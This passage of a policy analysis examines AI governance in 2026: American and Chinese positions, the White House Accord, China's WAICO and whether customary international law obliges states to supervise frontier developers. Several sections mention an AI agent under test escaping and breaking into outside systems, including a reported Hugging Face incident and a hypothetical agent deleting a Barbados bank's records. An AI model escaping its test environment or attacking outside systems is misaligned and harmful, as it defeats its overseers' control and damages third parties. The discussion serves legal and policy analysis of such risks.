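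Kratsios took a firmer position in New Delhi a year later, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." But the same day, the United States and India promised to pursue "a global approach to AI" that favoured entrepreneurs, according to eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The administration evidently objects more to common restrictions, and to bodies that might impose them, than to common policies in general.

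In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Prosecutors usually act after someone has broken the law, so this would do little to prevent a first accident. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also argued that the same people who predicted disaster from global warming were now predicting it from AI. This argument is weak because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, and the warnings about AI now come partly from the heads of companies that build it.

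On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed very careful management, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He therefore agrees with supporters of global rules that the risks have to be managed, but disagrees about who should manage them.

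### What Washington does instead

Washington's main offer to other countries is American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a programme that sells packages of American AI, which can include a partner country's own leading companies. The government would add loans, a new fund at the World Bank and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. NIST, the US standards institute, would help develop standards for secure AI agents, work that Kratsios wants industry to lead. Other countries could then follow American standards without governments negotiating them.

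A second track, called Pax Silica, links the United States with countries important to the supply of chips, minerals and energy. On 15 November, ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the Call for Control, so governments can join the American coalition and still support the campaign for common safeguards.

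The administration is also willing to give orders. In June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Anthropic did not think the security concern justified the order. Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) reported that Washington tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips in November, which experts said closed a significant loophole.

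The government relies mostly on promises to manage safety inside the companies. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House added a broader set of promises in September.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according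 to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord does include Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call.

The companies promised four layers of control. On 3 December, they met administration officials and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates. SpaceX took part in place of xAI.

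| What each company promised in September | What it agreed to do in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor its models in training and use, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
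| An independent committee of the board that receives their reports | Aim for the committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord improves on the international texts by covering training as well as use, so it would apply to an incident like the Hugging Face attack. It also now has deadlines, which the Paris Call lacks, so on 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is.

The Accord is much weaker on what the auditor must do. It neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. All four layers consist of the company and people it has hired. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, but a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

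The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that this may raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. The Accord also has some of the biggest companies writing the standards, which is awkward for an administration that says safety rules entrench those companies. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

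### Where the position is not uniform

American officials keep attending meetings whose aims their government rejects. Bessent took part in the Paris Call talks, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Attending does not commit Washington to anything, but it lets American officials influence a text before deciding whether to sign.

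The United States has not supported a French proposal for a G7 working group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, sought support for it at two ministerial meetings in September and October. She told the French Senate in November that Washington would not join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). A White House official called the plan vague and feared it would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal policy on all AI. Its report on risks and opportunities is due about 1 February 2027. France wants to resume talks in December, so they may take place before the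 US assessment is finished.

China is not in the G7, and all seven members have elected governments, so the arguments about rivals and voters do little to explain this refusal. The complaint about vagueness is more relevant, but negotiators could have answered it by writing a clearer mandate.

The administration does not always favour local government at home either. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from the cost of varying state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). California has nevertheless passed laws on approving AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits. The administration can reply that different rules in every state cost more than one national rule. European governments could make much the same argument for common international standards.

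Some American companies want more international rules on AI than their government does. At the G7 summit in June, Sam Altman asked for an international forum with globally accepted testing standards. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", he told the leaders, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Companies that operate worldwide have commercial reasons to prefer one set of tests to many, but Altman's request weakens the claim that such standards would necessarily hold the industry back.

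Congress may act first. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The outgoing Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's principles, including outside evaluation. If it does not pass before the session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, but Trump could veto it, and an override needs two thirds of each house. Congress also cannot make a president negotiate a treaty. The election is therefore more likely to lead to binding national audits than to an American signature on an international agreement. Such audits could still help foreign governments by giving them better evidence about American models than companies'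 own promises do.

### Who protects other countries?

Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. None of those people abroad can vote out an American government that supervises the companies badly. Democratic accountability is a good reason for Americans to prefer national control, but it gives everyone else little reason to rely on that control. The June order, for example, dealt with the danger of frontier models by cutting foreigners off. Macron welcomed the recognition that the models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist".

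The United States replies that somebody has to supervise AI companies, and only it can supervise American ones. This argument has considerable merit. The administration got two of the world's most powerful models taken offline within days, which no UN body could have done. American officials can demand a company's records and prosecute its executives. The European Union can fine developers, but perhaps not for accidents during testing.

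Foreign governments have more power over finished models, because they can set conditions for access to their markets, as Macron has urged. But Vance said in 2025 that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. Washington thus asks other countries to leave supervision to the United States, which leaves much of it to the companies. Its position would be more convincing if the law required the Accord's audits.

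By the same reasoning, only China would supervise Chinese companies. If one of them lost control of an AI agent, Americans would depend on China's rules just as Barbadians now depend on those of the United States.

Sharing warnings would reduce that exposure without giving anyone else control over American companies. The United States has already agreed with China, its main rival, to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is part of what it refused its G7 allies.

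## China's case for cooperation through the UN without a slowdown

Unlike the United States government, China wants global rules on AI, but neither government wants to slow down. Chinese leaders argue that states should make the rules together, mainly through the UN, while every country continues to develop the technology. In November 2026, a commentator in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) shared the worry of many supporters of a slowdown that AI is advancing quickly and governance lags behind, but proposed speeding up governance instead. Another state newspaper, the Global Times, had already responded with suspicion to Amodei's call for pacing.

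### Four linked claims

President Xi Jinping set out China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China holds that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that people must always keep it under their control. It wants talks on an international institution to govern AI to take place within the UN. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American limits on chip exports.

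The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds practical steps such as testing for risks, sharing information about threats, and supporting the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue. It also promises to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", as Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes.

The other claims depend on the right to develop AI. If every country has that right, a few rich states should not write the rules alone, and a state that withholds chips is violating the right. Human control is the only limit on it. But the Initiative has no rule for when the two conflict. Supporters of a ban are most concerned about such a case, where a model would help a country's economy but nobody knows how to control it.

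Xi repeated these themes in Shanghai in July 2026. He said AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" rather than one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. He also warned governments against applying the idea of national security too broadly. The Business Times' *Waico* presents this warning as a rebuttal of American policy.

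The American order against foreign use of Anthropic's models illustrates this complaint well. The complaint is weaker for chips used in frontier training, because most plans for enforcing a treaty depend on controlling them. If the United States lifted its chip controls for nothing in return, Chinese developers could train larger models and other states would know no more about them.

In Shenzhen in November, Xi asked Trump for more cooperation to prevent risks and keep AI under human control, according to Key4Biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*. The leaders reached no agreement on rules, chips or safety limits. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi had told business leaders the day before the meeting that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" and that innovations had reached millions of households. China is asking other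 countries to cooperate on AI's dangers while it intends to keep expanding its own AI industry.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Li warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa, and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) gives the full list. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Sputnik, 2026). By November there were 38 signatories. No G7 or EU country has signed, and India chose to stay out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

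China describes all 38 as founding members, but most have not yet accepted the agreement as binding. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) ratified it on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so, the business newspaper Yicai (2026) reported. Russia's government followed later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti (2026).

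The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date for both the Russian decree and the agreement. If the agreement did take effect that day, a third state must also have ratified it, but Klerk.ru does not name one and may have confused the two dates. Representatives of the members have already held a first meeting in Beijing.

Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the most detailed account of WAICO's powers. According to this account, the organisation deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help with training, encourage open-source development, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions would let it inspect a laboratory or stop a training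 run. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported in July that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a member's AI development.

A Council of all members makes the decisions. Two thirds of the members must be present. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could carry a decision. With only three members, two could hold a meeting. Magliveras calculates that one vote could then decide a question, though that would require the other member present to abstain.

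On these terms China has no veto, whereas MIRI's draft treaty gives one to both China and the United States. China would have influence in other ways. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and China has much more AI technology to offer than any other member. Members will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, but WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves, which would allow Chinese companies to fund it.

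WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's insistence on working through the UN. It operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) points out, although its agreement commits it to support the UN's work on AI. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. His presence makes it harder to describe WAICO as a rival to the UN, but it does not show which of the two China will use when it wants a rule adopted. China has to deal with the Americans and Europeans in the UN General Assembly, but not in WAICO.

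At WAICO's first meeting, Iran's delegates asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, condemned "unilateral coercive measures" and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Governments outside WAICO have similar priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the UN's Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to put help with capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation that offers training and technology will therefore appeal to many governments, whatever China's motives are.

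### Human control at home

In his Shanghai speech, Xi spoke of "loss of control" in connection with AI, the first time he is known to have done so. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes this in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, but says Xi may not have meant what safety researchers mean by the term. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Chatham House goes further and interprets human control in China as control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

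Chinese rules support much of that reading. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test the model with questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks concern what a model writes, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", so a model could pass and still be able to break out of a test environment.

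The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have applied to a Chinese equivalent of the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

Other Chinese documents more directly address the dangers that worry Miotti or Amodei. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, but companies do not have to follow the framework. In March 2024, leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing with Bengio and other foreign researchers. They proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power or helps to build weapons of mass destruction. The statement is good evidence that some influential Chinese experts share the concern, but they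 were not speaking for the government.

In July, Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response systems. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects this to bring more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, says that for now China concentrates on how models are used and makes only modest demands on the underlying models.

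A government that closely controls its companies for political reasons could also use that control for safety. If Chinese officials learned of a dangerous model, they could probably make its developer withdraw it within days, as American officials did with Anthropic's models in June. But they would first have to look for the danger, and the registration tests mostly check for other things.

### Why China is missing from the Call for Control and the Paris Call

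The foreign ministry's account of WAICO in November did not mention the Paris Call or the Call for Control, so outsiders have to infer why China did not join them. China's stated preference for the UN could explain its absence from the Paris Call, which a single government organised and which relies on a network of testing institutes that China does not belong to. It does not explain much about China's absence from the Call for Control, which asks UN members to explore a new institution, as Xi did in 2023. Despite this preference, China has signed the declarations of the Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi summits, all held outside the UN. WAICO membership does not prevent a state from joining the Call for Control either, since Kenya has signed both that text and the WAICO agreement.

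The content of the texts may explain more. Both calls would open companies' models to outside testers, at least partly, whereas the summit declarations that China signed contain nothing so specific. China also did not sign the 2024 Seoul statement on severe risks. Chinese leaders may be reluctant to let foreigners examine their companies' models, especially while the United States is trying to hold those companies back. However, the pattern is based on only a handful of texts, and the United States did not join either of this year's calls.

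### Two readings of China's motives

Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, argues that China's concern about the digital divide is genuine and that its training could bring real benefits. He considers it far-fetched to see technical help as a way of imposing Chinese values, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. There are also reasons to think China is interested in safety. Its own companies now build models near the frontier, so an accident could start in China. Tanner and colleagues report that in Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models.

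On the other reading, China uses safety and aid to gain influence. Another analyst told Eco-Business that AI cooperation could become a new phase of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, because countries that adopt Chinese models and standards will become more closely tied to China. Schaefer thinks that popular open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. China also plans about 5,000 training places through regional groups such as the African Union, according to Chatham House, and people tend to keep using the systems they trained on.

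The two motives can coexist. Lu suggests that Chinese leaders talk more about safety now partly because a country that wants to lead has to address other countries' concerns. Even an insincere promise can be useful if others can hold China to it. Still, foreign governments need to know how far they can rely on China to cooperate when that means giving up something it wants. They can't judge this from the training places, because China would offer those with either motive. Decisions that require China to make sacrifices are better evidence.

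| Decision | What would suggest that safety comes first | What would suggest that influence or access comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing model weights | They apply to dangerous models, at home and abroad | They apply only to foreign users |
| New domestic tests | They look for loss of control, including in unreleased models | They still look mainly for forbidden content |
| An accident at a Chinese company | China quickly warns the states at risk | Other states learn of it from the victims |
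| WAICO's technical standards | Members may test Chinese models, and foreign products can qualify | Chinese products have an advantage |
| Talks on chip controls | China offers checks on how it uses the chips | China wants the controls lifted without checks |

The first of these decisions may come soon. According to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether the motive is safety or fear of losing valuable know-how. A limit on foreign users alone would do little for safety, because anyone in China could still download the weights. It would also resemble the American controls that China calls unjust.

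## Do states already have a legal duty to prevent harm from frontier AI?

The United States and China may already have some duties to prevent harm from frontier AI under customary international law, even without the new agreements that governments and campaigners propose. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. The Call for Control, a statement by leaders published by the President of the Republic of Finland, says that AI must be developed and used "in line with international law", but it does not say what that law requires.

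No international court has ruled on frontier AI, so anyone who claims that a duty exists has to argue from older cases about fumes, sea mines and river pollution.

### The no-harm rule

In the early twentieth century, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, if the harm is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada had a duty to make sure the smelter operated lawfully, even though it was privately owned. However, Canada had agreed beforehand to pay for damage, so the case is a weaker precedent than is often assumed.

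In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines. The Court did not find that Albania had laid them, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

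In 2010 the Court ruled on a dispute over pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. It confirmed that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina as their treaty required, but Argentina could not prove that the operating mill had polluted the river. The Court therefore declared that Uruguay had breached the treaty but awarded Argentina no money, and the mill stayed open.

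Lawyers call the principle behind these cases the no-harm rule. The difference between its two main versions matters for AI. The version in the pulp mills case protects the environment, while the Corfu Channel version protects any right of another state, but only against a danger the host state knows about.

### The 2001 articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives the most detailed account of the rule. The Commission is a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state, however distant.

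The Commission's definition combines probability and harm, so it covers both a small chance of disaster and a high chance of lesser damage. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage abroad. The expected loss is $100 million a year, the same as from an accident that causes $100 million of damage every year. The Commission does not tell states to multiply probability by harm in this way.

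The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to an introduction published by the United Nations, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. They bind states only where they restate customary law. The basic duty of prevention is probably customary law, but details such as deadlines probably are not.

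### The climate opinion

The International Court of Justice brought much of this law together in its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. Small island states had led the campaign for the opinion. It is not binding but offers authoritative guidance on existing law, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025).

The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence. A state must take reasonable care in its circumstances, but it does not have to succeed in preventing harm. The Court expects a working national system of laws, procedures and enforcement that covers private companies as well as public bodies. A state must do more when harm is more likely or more serious, and when it has more money and expertise. It may not wait for scientific certainty before acting if there are "plausible indications" of a risk.

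The Court added that standards of care can come from non-binding texts as well as treaties. A lawyer could therefore cite the Bletchley and Seoul declarations as evidence of what a careful government does about frontier AI, even though neither is legally binding.

States also have a duty to cooperate. They must try in good faith to find suitable forms of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. The United States could cite its attendance at AI summits and its planned incident channel with China as evidence that it is meeting this duty. A government that refused all discussion of a serious shared risk would have a weaker case.

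The Court also held that states owe their climate duties to all other states, so even a state that has not been specially harmed can object to a breach. A similar rule for AI would let any government challenge lax supervision without waiting for an accident. But the Court based its conclusion on the common interest in "global environmental commons" such as the atmosphere and the high seas. An AI threat to human survival would affect a common interest at least as strong, but a threat to one bank's security would not.

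All of this concerns the environment and applies to most AI harm only by analogy. The Court also called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because science has established the risk beyond dispute. Experts agree less about the risk of losing control of AI.

### What a careful host state would have to do

If the 2001 articles did apply to frontier AI, the state where a developer trains its models would have five main tasks.

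| Duty | What the articles require | What it could mean for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (article 7) | An assessment of possible harm abroad before the state approves the activity | Tests for hacking ability, weapons knowledge and loss of control, starting before the largest training runs |
| Licensing (article 6) | Approval in advance, and new approval for any major change | A licence to train above a threshold, and another before an agent gets internet access |
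| Supervision (article 5) | Laws, monitoring and enforcement | Inspectors who can examine unreleased models, and a regulator that can withdraw the licence |
| Notification (article 8) | A timely warning to the states at risk, with the technical information behind it | A warning to other governments about a dangerous test result |
| Consultation (article 9) | Talks in good faith about precautions, if any state concerned asks for them | Talks with Barbados, for example, about how the developer isolates its agents |

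A company may carry out the risk assessment itself, but the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate the assessment and will accept responsibility for the authority's conclusions. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors and no official has to approve the result. China's licensing rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public. Neither system would therefore clearly meet the standard for a dangerous model still in testing.

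In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States helped to defeat the defence that a government's own laws gave it no power to act, which a government could raise today if it had no legal power to inspect an AI laboratory. British shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care it ordinarily took in its domestic affairs, but the arbitrators preferred the broader American definition of due diligence. They criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

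The rules on notification fit AI less well. The Commission had in mind a factory or dam that threatens identifiable states, whereas an AI agent on the internet could reach almost any country. The host state is supposed to wait up to six months for the other states' replies before it authorises the activity, which is longer than many developers go between model releases. An affected state cannot veto the activity. If the talks fail, the host may go ahead, provided it takes the other state's interests into account.

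This is a serious limit for supporters of a ban. They could argue that no precaution would make superintelligence safe enough to authorise, so a careful state would have to refuse permission. But the articles leave that judgement to the host state in the first instance, and they deal with activities that international law does not prohibit.

### How lawyers apply these rules to AI

Some lawyers think existing law already requires governments to act. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit research group Partnership on AI, says states "arguably" have a duty of care when they allow people to develop and use AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty protects foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign governments, and applies whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023), a chapter in a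 handbook on warfare, also approaches AI through due diligence.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the stronger claim that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle, which it considers a general principle of international law. Under that principle, uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible.

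Four months after that article appeared, the Court gave precaution a smaller role, treating it as a guide to how much care a state must take under its existing duty of prevention. This matters much more for AI than for climate change, where the duty plainly applies, because Druzin and colleagues need precaution to help establish that states have a duty at all. Their argument from the right to life is more likely to hold up after the Court's opinion.

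### Does the rule cover harm done by software?

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and social policies. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a state's stockpiled weapons explode by accident, but not the use of those weapons in war, because stockpiling them does not itself cause that use.

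The example suggests that loss of control fits the articles better than misuse does. A model that escapes from its own test resembles the explosion in the depot, while a model that a criminal uses to design a virus resembles the weapon that someone later fires. But explosives are dangerous because of their physical properties, and a model is information. An agent that damages a power station has physical effects in the country it attacks, but one that deletes bank records has hardly any. The International Law Commission's later principles on compensation have the same scope, as its commentary confirms, so they do not solve this problem.

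Some scholars would apply the older no-harm rule to computers without relying on the articles. In *Duties Owed*, Walton proposes holding states liable for failing to prevent or redress cross-border harm, as a way to deal with minor state-sponsored cyberattacks. A runaway AI agent is a harder case because no state sponsored it.

The Corfu Channel rule is not limited to the physical world, but states dispute whether it binds them in cyberspace. In UN talks, they have agreed that they should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but they have called this norm voluntary. Finland, Norway, France and the Netherlands nevertheless consider due diligence in cyberspace a legal duty, while Britain and Israel doubt that customary law imposes one. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) examines this dispute and the position statements that a growing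 number of states have published.

A practice becomes custom only if states regard it as law, and the sceptics have the better evidence about what states have accepted. Supporters reply that the Corfu Channel judgment set out a general rule, which states need not approve again for each new technology. A court could reasonably decide either way. If it accepted the duty, it would still have to decide whether a company's runaway agent can violate another state's rights when nobody ordered it to attack.

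Agents may also act in ways their developers do not expect, and states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, as Just Security points out. The International Law Commission judges foreseeability by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant. Since the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, a careful government has known that an agent under test can break into outside systems, even though nobody can predict which bank an agent will attack.

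It is harder to show that a government should have foreseen human extinction. In the climate opinion, the Court relied heavily on reports by the UN's climate science panel. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI could play a similar role. If it clearly warned a government about loss of control, that government could no longer easily claim ignorance.

### When a company's act becomes a state's problem

The law of state responsibility sets out when a state has breached international law and what it must then do. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries, police and other organs, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private AI company normally falls into neither group. Taxing a company, licensing it or buying its products does not make it part of the state.

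But a state is also responsible for what its own officials fail to do. The International Court of Justice explained that if a government fails to regulate private emissions with enough care, that failure is itself the breach. Nobody then has to show that a company acted for the state. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer if the state had a duty to supervise it.

There is a precedent for a state accepting responsibility for an accident at a private company. In 1986, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel severely polluted the Rhine, and Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for failing to regulate the industry well enough to prevent the accident. A duty of care was easier to establish for a chemical spill into a river than it would be for a cyberattack.

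A state could be more directly responsible if it was closely involved in the harm. For example, if officials ordered a company to test an AI agent against a foreign network, the attack could count as the state's own act.

### Duties to protect life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, requires states to protect life against threats from private parties as well as from their own officials. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the covenant extended this duty to cover company activities that directly and foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad.

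The committee's interpretations are influential but not binding. The United States has ratified the covenant but denies that it protects people outside American territory. China has signed it but not ratified it. People elsewhere therefore cannot rely on this duty to protect them from AI developed in these two countries, where most frontier AI is built.

The argument is stronger for a superintelligence that could kill everyone, because the people at risk would include Americans at home. The covenant would require the United States to protect them whether or not it applies abroad, and that protection would also benefit Barbadians. Druzin and colleagues use the right to life as a reason for governments to regulate before anyone dies. Enforcement would still be difficult, because the United States ratified the covenant on the understanding that its courts could not apply it directly.

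A stolen bank balance would rarely engage the right to life. An attack that shut down a hospital could.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention, the one treaty written specifically for AI, does little to fill the gaps. Its parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.

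For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply if an agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital, but it is less clear that it would apply if the agent stole from a bank.

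The convention was still not in force in the autumn of 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By 23 October, only one of its 21 signatories, the European Union, had ratified it, according to the treaty database. The EU's ratification, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state.

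Barbados and China have not signed the convention. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified it. In Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law" because governments gain a good reputation by signing a binding text whose institutions have not started work. Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet to interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out, but the meeting will not be a court and will have no power to punish anyone.

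### An agent breaks into a bank in Barbados

Suppose a company in state A is testing an unreleased agent. The agent escapes, breaks into a bank in Barbados and deletes account records. The bank closes for a week and loses $40 million. State A has no licensing system, and its officials knew of an earlier escape at the same company. Mottley would have the company pay, but Barbados might also have a claim against state A.

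Barbados first needs a rule that state A has broken, and it could lose the whole case at this step. It would rely on the Corfu Channel case and use the 2001 articles to explain what due diligence means. State A would answer that due diligence in cyberspace is voluntary and that deleted records are not a physical consequence.

If it did not, Barbados would next have to connect the failure to state A. The escape was the company's act, so Barbados would complain about state A's failure to supervise the company. The earlier escape would help Barbados greatly because it shows that officials knew of the danger. Without it, and without any public record of similar incidents, state A could plausibly say that nobody had foreseen the attack.

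Barbados would then compare state A's conduct with what a careful government would have done. It would have a strong case for a breach if state A had not licensed the company, had not inspected it and had not responded to a known escape. But state A would have done its duty if it had licensed the company, inspected it regularly and ordered repairs after the first escape, and the agent had got out through a flaw no expert knew about. The bank would then bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the company.

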